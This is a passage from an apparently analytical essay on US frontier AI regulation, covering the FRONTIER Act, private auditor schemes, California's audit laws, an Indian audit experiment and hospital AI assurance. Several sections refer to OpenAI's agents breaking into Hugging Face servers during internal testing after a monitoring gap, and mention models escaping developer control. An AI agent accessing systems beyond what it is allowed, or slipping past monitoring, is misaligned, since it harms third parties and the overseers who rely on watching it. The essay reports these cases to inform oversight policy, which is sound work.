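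Press accounts often confuse the FRONTIER Act with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, an earlier discussion draft that the same two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published in June 2026. The 269-page draft, which never had a bill number, also covered subjects such as the workforce and sharing information about cyber threats. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have displaced for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

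On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turned one part of the draft into a bill. The bill displaces state rules on fewer subjects than the draft (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting), but it has no expiry date. According to a summary from Trahan's office, it is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also omits the draft's protections for whistleblowers. Confusing the bill with the draft can change the argument. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, attached the three-year limit to the "Frontier AI Act" when she reported a Utah lawmaker's complaint that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Under the July bill, states would have to wait until Congress changed the law before they could regulate the subjects it covers.

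### Congress or the states

The industry wants one rulebook because a company that sells nationwide otherwise has to follow up to fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate therefore isn't good evidence of what companies spend on complying with state law.

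CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, draws better evidence from the laws themselves. Keith reports his example of online safety laws that make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Schruers also worries that small businesses will withdraw from states where compliance costs too much. These are real problems, but the FRONTIER Act would solve neither, because it leaves laws protecting children to the states and its duties fall on companies that train very large models.

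State lawmakers answer that states acted because Congress didn't. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter in June against the draft's three-year freeze. One signer was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whom Keith quotes. His own AI safety bill died in Utah's senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. He thinks Congress can learn from what states try, but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines, the main subject of the FRONTIER Act, to the federal government. He and the Act's supporters disagree partly about whether Congress can be trusted to act and to keep its law current.

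The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado, one of the main targets, rewrote its law before a court ruled on the lawsuits against it.

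OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism". In a normal federal scheme, Congress sets a standard and the states work within it. Under OpenAI's plan, the states would first pass similar laws, each requiring a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits, and Congress could later build a national standard on them. The federal government would keep national security and highly technical reviews, and the states would lead on child safety, energy and education. The states would not have to wait for Congress, but they might not agree on the details. Anthropic opposes federal preemption of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

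### The November rewrite and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws stand. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

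If the national rules are a floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Fiefia's Utah bill gave developers 15 days to report an incident. The July bill's 72-hour deadline would override that provision, but not a state deadline of 24 hours. If a state had a faster deadline but a weaker audit, a court might have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause. Companies would also lose most of what they wanted from preemption, because a developer selling nationwide would have to meet the strictest state's rules and might find it easiest to follow them everywhere.

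Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but Trump can still veto their bills. The current bill lapses when this Congress ends, so Trahan will have to reintroduce it in January. More than two dozen House members have joined a cross-party AI safety caucus, which Moran co-chairs. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Even so, nobody on Keith's panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

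### Whether the rules would go out of date

In an interview with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), Wheeler answers the objection that AI will change faster than national rules by calling for more agile regulation. He says this would probably need a new agency, because existing ones lack the culture, structure and staff. The FRONTIER Act would provide some of that agility. It names no benchmark, so OpenAI could still replace a compromised test within weeks. The Under Secretary would review the rules for safety frameworks at least once a year, and would have to revoke the licence of any auditor whose methods became obsolete. Changing a regulation would still take months, because the public must have a chance to comment.

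The bill's weak point is the threshold that determines which models it covers. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model may one day need fewer than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a model. Letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold too would fix this.

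Waiting for the technology to settle can also do harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* points out that doctors had identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the mid-19th century, but the federal government did not limit the dust that causes it until 1969.

### Whether large developers would write the rules

The same column warns that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they design it. It compares OpenAI's support for CAISI with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's 2022 campaign to have his industry supervised by an underfunded agency instead of a tougher one. Nearly every AI company belongs to a standards consortium run by CAISI's parent body, so the column argues that CAISI is unlikely to be independent. Expensive rules can also benefit large companies, which can afford a long approval process that would ruin a newcomer.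 Wheeler calls licensing anti-competitive for this reason.

One reply is that the companies want different things. Anthropic would let an agency block releases, while Meta rejects review before release and warns that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead. Google prefers to certify its own models to an industry-funded body. These differences make it harder for the industry to dictate a single law, though none of the proposals is disinterested. The industry has also lost some large fights. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

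Legislators can also limit the advantage of size. The FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest audits for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which spares most newcomers. The bill is stricter on at least one point than the proposal from Anthropic, a company that wants regulation. It would give developers three days to report stolen weights, instead of the 15 Anthropic proposes.

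## The case for private auditors under public supervision

Enforcing even a strict rule requires someone who can tell whether a company has met it. Public agencies may lack the specialists to do this, and developers have an interest in being found compliant. Supporters of supervised private auditing therefore want the government to decide how safe AI systems must be and to license private auditors, who would use their own technical staff to check compliance.

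### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They thought that AI would need new methods of regulation and that a market could attract the money and talent to invent them. So they proposed an industry of private regulators whose services AI companies would have to buy.

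Suppose a government wants to keep AI models from helping amateurs break into computer networks. A regulatory market would work roughly like this:

1. The government sets the outcome. It might require that amateurs with access to a model do no better in hacking trials than amateurs without it.
2. Private regulators apply for licences, and the government grants them to those whose methods look likely to achieve the outcome.
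3. Every developer has to sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services.
4. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, tests the developer's models and inspects its work.
5. The government checks the results for each regulator's clients and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

One regulator might rely on hired hackers and another on software that reads a model's internal activity. The government wouldn't have to choose between these methods, and both regulators would have a commercial reason to find ones that work better or cost less. The main difference from self-regulation is that the government, not the companies, chooses the outcome.

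The last step is the hardest because catastrophes are rare. A government can compare regulators by counting their clients' road accidents, but a careless regulator of frontier models might look excellent for years because nothing had gone wrong yet. Hadfield and Clark's later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), concedes that the approach won't work in all circumstances and asks governments only to include it among their options. It also cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to the industry but came to favour a market in AI testing companies.

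### FINRA and its record

In American debates the usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates stockbrokers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that membership is compulsory and that the industry funds FINRA. FINRA writes and enforces rules that bind its members with the force of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can add or delete rules. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry governors cannot outvote the public ones.

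FINRA seems better at making brokers' misconduct public than at keeping offenders out of the industry. It runs a public register of brokers' disciplinary histories, and nothing comparable exists for AI developers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), which uses data from that register, reports that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year.

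One of its worst failures involved Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud by selling certificates of deposit through his own brokerage. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff held back partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore within their authority. The SEC did no better, and its inspector general later found that its Fort Worth staff had suspected Stanford since 1997.

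The Stanford case gives little reason to choose a public agency over a private body, since both missed the fraud. But it shows how much the limits of a checker's authority matter. An AI version of FINRA that covered only released models might have ignored a warning about the internal test behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Thomas would avoid that gap by requiring models for internal use to pass safety evaluations too. His main argument for a private body is that it could hire the experts it needs. He estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. But it has repeatedly set up private bodies with industry money and expert staff. Thomas also notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent federal agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit. He would fund the body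 through a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its budget.

### Google's industry-funded regulator

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a body of this kind, called a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, preferred the idea to direct government regulation, Fortune reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis’ FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). The White House accord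 that followed in September created no such body.

Under Google's plan, any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member of FARO. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, though Google doesn't say which group would have the majority. A federal department, such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy, would supervise FARO and could veto its rules. FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances, which they would need to test whether a model can help build weapons.

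At first, however, FARO would do little checking itself, unlike FINRA, whose own staff examine brokers. Each developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also attest to FARO that it had done so. Audits against common technical standards would begin once those standards existed.

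The protections Google proposes for audited companies are also generous. Auditors would receive a predefined set of documents, such as model cards. Companies could respond to the findings and present a plan for fixing problems before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to FARO in confidence. Some of this is justified, since a public report on a weak safeguard could help attackers. But an auditor with only a fixed set of documents, and no list of the company's runs, would probably have missed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

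Google's plan would reserve a special regulator for national security and public safety risks from frontier models, and leave widely used products such as chatbots mostly to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that by drawing this line, Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. Hadfield and Clark would have left that decision to the government.

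### California's verifiers and auditor registry

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on independent AI assessment on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes the laws as a framework for outside evaluations and audits, but neither requires developers to undergo them.

SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria, including technical expertise and independence from the companies being assessed. It must also decide when to suspend or remove an organisation, for example for misleading the state or for lapses in cybersecurity. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) allows developers to pay these organisations at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that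 followed a recognised standard but need not treat it as decisive.

The 2025 version went much further. Private bodies would have certified AI models, and a certified developer facing a claim for injury or property damage would have started with a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier. A June 2026 draft replaced that plan with a seven-member commission that would write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have expertise in every industry that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law contains neither the presumption nor the commission.

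The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors themselves. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the controls an AI system needs under state law without registering with the agency. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes several rules on independence:

- An auditor may not audit a system or control that it helped to design or run.
- A person may not seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it.
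- A person who worked for the company on the matter under audit has to wait 12 months before auditing it.
- The report must list what the auditor could not assess and any serious gaps in its access.

The rule on access gaps may be the most useful, because a reader could tell a thorough audit from a two-week visit. But under AB 1405 the auditor need only give the report to the audited company, and no one has to publish it. Registration is also weak evidence of skill, since auditors describe their own methods and qualifications. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, but must first give it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

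### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a developer could follow a model through training and internal use instead of seeing the finished product shortly before release. If monitoring failed during a test, the evaluator might notice the same day, whereas an annual auditor might arrive ten months later.

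An evaluator who spends months working alongside a developer's safety team may come to share its assumptions, or hope for a job there. The promises are also voluntary, so no public authority licenses the evaluators or protects them if they report something embarrassing.

Anthropic's proposal for legislation, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, would deal with some of this. Independent evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. They would publish a review saying whether they disagreed with the developer's main claims about risk. They would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish their concerns, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. The public would learn much less from Google's confidential reports.

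### Who chooses and pays the checker

An auditor's independence depends a great deal on who can hire it, pay it and get rid of it. The arrangements differ as follows:

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer can switch; the government can withdraw the licence |
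| FINRA | Nobody: FINRA examines all its members | The industry, through a compulsory body | The SEC can sanction FINRA; a broker cannot replace it |
| FARO, early stage | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless FARO makes a rule against it |
| California | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer, but never according to the result | The developer can go elsewhere; the state can remove the auditor's status |
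| Embedded evaluators | The developer | No law settles this | The developer, since the promise is voluntary |

Of these examples, only FINRA does not let firms choose who checks them. The White House accord also leaves that choice to the companies. Keith reports that legislators in Utah are considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay the auditors. An experiment in India tested one way to prevent such conflicts.

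### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. The state's pollution regulator approved the auditors, but each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly. Auditors measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater and sent their reports to the regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could expect the factory to hire someone else the following year.

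Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. About half kept the old arrangement for two years. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

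- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could not choose a friendly one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool instead of letting the factories pay them.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements shortly afterwards. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year they paid auditors more if their readings had matched the back-checks.

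The researchers also sent engineers to measure pollution at factories under the old system, to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the engineers found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and also reported more honestly under the new one, so the change in incentives seems to have mattered, not just differences in the auditors' character or skill.

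At the end of the experiment, pollution from factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties once the regulator had accurate reports.

The researchers changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks. A government that copied only the cheapest of these changes might get a much smaller effect.

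### What carries over to AI

The most transferable finding is that an official licence did not keep the auditors honest. Every auditor in Gujarat had the regulator's approval, including those who reported false readings. California's designation of verifiers and its registry could have the same problem, because a developer can still switch verifiers after an unwelcome report. California forbids payment that depends on the result of an assessment, but a factory in Gujarat did not need such a contract term for its auditor to understand what result it wanted.

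Back-checks could also work for AI. A safety institute such as CAISI could repeat a random tenth of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model and compare the results. The institute would need far fewer staff than if it ran every test itself, and the auditor would not know in advance which results would be checked.

The comparison is weaker on measurement. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and regulators could measure whether a factory exceeded it. Nobody has an instrument that measures how likely a model is to help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Two honest auditors could run different tests and disagree, and a back-check might only confirm that the auditor and the checker had run the same inadequate test. AI auditors may often not know the answer, a problem the experiment did not address because it dealt with auditors who knew the answer and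 lied about it.

CCIA's Matt Schruers similarly asks legislators to define what an AI audit would measure before they require one, and suggests using standards such as those from the International Organization for Standardization. The measure is easiest to define for audits of procedure. An auditor can establish whether a developer monitored all its training runs, much as an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions, and random assignment should make the auditor more willing to report what it finds. The auditor would still have to use judgement to decide whether the monitoring was good enough.

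Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories, and truthful audits would probably have changed little without that power. Better auditing of frontier models in the United States would therefore need to come with some of the enforcement powers in the FRONTIER Act, or at least with publication of the audit results.

### Competition on leniency

Critics of regulatory markets fear that developers would pick the easiest regulator. If one private regulator wants three months to test a model and another promises to finish in two weeks, a company racing its competitors has a reason to choose the second. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw the licences of lax regulators, but official approval did not prevent lax auditing in Gujarat.

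Pielemeier and colleagues found that, of the five companies they compared, Anthropic gave the most detail on keeping assessors independent, including the idea of assigning them to developers at random. Anthropic also suggests paying assessors from government money or a shared fund, which would bring its plan close to the Gujarat system. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient assessor with next year's contract. It could still offer one of the assessor's staff a job after the audit, which AB 1405 would permit as long as nobody had discussed the job during the audit.

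Random assignment gives up part of the original idea. Hadfield and Clark wanted private regulators to compete for clients because competition would push them to invent better methods. With a lottery, a regulator gets the same work whether it improves or not. One compromise would be to give more assignments to assessors whose findings held up best in back-checks, so that they compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing the developer.

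### Whether enough auditors exist

Four trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 in a letter to California's legislature. They called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, professional rules and resources for complex audits. The groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but their description broadly fits what Brundage and colleagues found.

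Having few auditors also makes supervision harder. Suppose only three organisations can audit six frontier developers. A lottery would still work, but each developer would soon know all three auditors well. If one auditor did poor work, withdrawing its licence would remove a third of the country's capacity, so the government might tolerate the poor work instead. An auditor that had advised a developer or taken its funding would also have to drop out of some draws, leaving even fewer to choose from.

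Supporters reply that auditors will not appear until somebody has to hire them. The accord's deadlines and Illinois's audit duty should create some demand, and the federal draft of June 2026 would have created more by requiring large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Anthropic also proposes that the government fund new evaluation organisations and publish standards for them. Funding could help fairly quickly, because many people with the right skills already work for developers and might move for a similar salary. Training more auditors would take years, and California's registry will not open until 2029. Until then, audits of procedure look feasible for more firms than audits that judge how dangerous a model is.

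## The case for assurance where AI systems are used

A model's danger is easier to judge once someone has decided what to use it for. If a language model invents a detail in a hospital's newsletter, the result is embarrassing, but the same mistake in a discharge letter could lead a patient to take the wrong dose. Supporters of the fourth position therefore want hospitals, banks and employers to judge the systems they use, supervised by their existing regulators.

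Deployers also know things that developers don't. A hospital knows how ill its patients are, how quickly its laboratory returns blood tests and how many alarms its nurses already ignore. These all affect whether an AI warning helps, and they differ between hospitals.

Much sector regulation already exists, which is a practical advantage. The American Hospital Association lists rules that cover AI in American health care, including privacy law, bans on discrimination and the Food and Drug Administration's premarket testing of AI-enabled medical devices. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Lorica also prefers to start from existing law, applied sector by sector. He thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, and someone who thought it more likely would have less reason to share his preference.

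### What a deployer can do

A careful hospital first validates a new tool on its own patients, hiding the predictions from doctors and later comparing them with what happened. If the results are good enough, the hospital chooses the score that will trigger an alert and makes someone responsible for overruling the tool. It then monitors the tool, because patients and working habits change, and switches it off if its performance gets worse.

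Banks have a more developed system for checking models where they are used. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. The guidance called for "effective challenge" by people who understood the model, had no stake in it and had enough authority to force changes. For a credit model, they would examine the reasoning behind it and compare predicted defaults with actual ones. A bank remained responsible for models it bought from vendors, and regulators could inspect its work.

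Organisations without such a regulator can use general standards. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. An employer using AI to screen job applicants would assign responsibility for the tool, work out whom it could harm, measure its errors and decide what to do about them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and outside bodies can certify that the organisation meets them. The certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but a certified employer's tool could still screen applicants poorly.

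The EU's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, though the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027. Under Article 26, a deployer must, among other things:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative;
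- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell workers before using such a system in their workplace.

### How many hospitals check their AI

Most American hospitals now have something to validate. ASTP (2025), the health department's technology policy office, found that 71% used predictive AI in 2024. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, asked how many of their predictive models hospitals had evaluated on their own data. Among hospitals that used such models:

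| Practice | Share doing it for most or all models |
|---|---|
| Checking accuracy | 65.6% |
| Checking for bias | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 53.3% |
| All three | 46.7% |
| None of the three | 32.6% |

In ASTP's survey, 82% of hospitals said they had checked the accuracy of at least one of their models, and 79% said they had monitored at least one after introduction, Healthcare Dive reported. These figures depend heavily on the wording of the question, because a hospital could be counted if it tested one model and ignored the rest. The hospitals also assessed themselves, and about half of those surveyed did not respond.

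Local checking seems to be spreading, since Everson and colleagues report that slightly less than half of hospitals did it consistently in 2023. But a third of the hospitals using these models still had no routine check, and small hospitals may struggle to afford the staff. If 700 hospitals buy the same tool, each of them has to test it under use-based assurance. That is wasteful if the tool works equally well everywhere, but Epic's sepsis alert worked better at some hospitals than at others.

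### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had built and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

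*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. A score of 0.63 means that the model would rate a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis as higher risk than one who didn't about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

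Epic and the researchers had partly measured different things. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to help doctors. Epic replied that hospitals could reduce false alarms by setting a higher alert threshold. But hospitals would then also miss more cases, and the change would not improve the 0.63 figure, which already accounts for every possible threshold.

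*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first model with scores from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not have learned from any single national test where in that range its own score would fall.

Epic has since replaced the model with version 2, released in November 2022, which uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on each site's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions at four health systems. Version 2 scored between 0.82 and 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figures, and outscored the old version at every site.

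The sites still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. Staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

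Regulators have concentrated on disclosure. A federal rule published in January 2024 introduced transparency requirements for predictive models built into certified health-record software, as described in *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide for hospital governance teams. This information can help a hospital ask better questions about a model, but its staff still have to ask them. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running Epic's first model, four years after the study that exposed its weakness.

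The case partly supports use-based assurance, because researchers found the problem from patient records, without access to the inside of the proprietary model. But they published three years after the model's release, by which time many other hospitals had adopted it. A model can also be hard to withdraw once hospitals use it. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently for a fair comparison, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not turn them off.

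### Liability after harm

Liability is a form of assurance that applies after an injury, when a court examines what a company did to prevent it. The possibility of being examined gives the company a reason to do the preventive work, and keep records of it, beforehand.

Suppose a hospital's alert fails to flag a patient, who then dies. In a negligence claim, the family would have to show that the hospital owed the patient a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions and that this failure caused the death. Keith (2026) lists these elements in *Panel: AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*. When most hospitals validate their models locally, one that checks none of its own could find it harder to argue that its precautions were reasonable.

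The family might also sue the tool's maker for selling a defective product or giving inadequate warnings. Whether software counts as a product is not settled, but in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). In another case, a court allowed a job applicant to argue that the hiring-software firm Workday was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent.

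Developers can try to pass the cost on by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small clinic probably has to accept them. An injured patient who never signed the contract can usually still sue the provider, though the provider may then try to recover any damages it pays from the clinic.

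Two suits from 2026 test how far existing law reaches. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws over its agents' intrusions. In its defence, OpenAI says it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If he succeeds, a liability suit will have imposed something close to the prior approval that Congress has not enacted.

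Hacking law was written for people who mean to break in. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points to a recklessness standard in the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that standard applies to the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional. A company whose AI agent breaks into another firm's servers can say that it did not intend the access.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would close this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two standards:

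- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable, in criminal as well as civil law, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

The phrase "had reason to know" matters because without it a developer could protect itself by never testing for hacking ability. A developer that has published a system card about a model's hacking skills can hardly claim ignorance either. The argument in court would then be about which safeguards were reasonable.

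The broader AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for harm they cause, including emotional distress. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that developers and deployers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools while the United States lost ground to rivals. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also let people sue over hacking by agents, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for organisations that use agents, according to Crowell & Moring. A court could use such standards to judge whether a deployer had been careful.

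### What insurers add

An insurer that may have to pay for a deployer's mistakes has a reason to check the deployer's precautions. It could ask a hospital for validation records before offering cover, or charge more if there were none. It would also pay victims when the deployer could not afford to.

Insurers already expect claims under new state AI laws. Wiley Rein's *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability, Raise Insurance Risks* (2025) tells claims professionals that claims under some of these laws are certain. California's law on companion chatbots, for instance, allows damages starting at $1,000 per violation. Insurers can price this risk more easily because they can multiply that sum by a plausible number of violations.

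Rare disasters are much harder to price. Lorica doubts that a mandatory insurance market could work with so little historical data, and he asks how anyone would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company using it. A widely used model could also fail for thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers normally rely on claims not arriving all at once. The experts on Keith's panel discussed borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents through an industry pool.

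### What a deployer cannot see or stop

In the Epic study, outsiders measured a model's performance without examining its internals, which partly addresses critics' objection that a deployer has no way to inspect a general-purpose model. But the Epic model produced one score for one condition, so the researchers could count how often it was right. A language model that drafts letters and answers questions can go wrong in far more ways, and a hospital's test might include none of the rare ones.

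In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had a language model built into their patient records, and another 24.7% planned to add one within a year. But Everson and colleagues note that the science of checking these tools is still emerging. Among hospitals that did none of the three checks routinely for their predictive models, 28% were already using generative AI.

Human oversight is also weaker for AI agents than for systems that issue alerts. A nurse can consider a warning before acting on it, but an agent may take thousands of actions in an hour. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that detailed human supervision is often impossible and that companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. A deployer can still limit which accounts and systems an agent can reach, which may be more effective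 than asking an employee to read its logs.

The harder objection is that AI systems can cause harm before release. No hospital or bank was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Supporters can reply that a developer testing an agent is also using it, so negligence and hacking law apply to the developer like anyone else. But a court would act only after the break-in, and no sector regulator was supervising the test. Lorica prefers sector law but accepts the objection in practice, since he would require developers to watch for unauthorised agent activity and report serious incidents involving internal models.

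### How a rule on deployers can backfire

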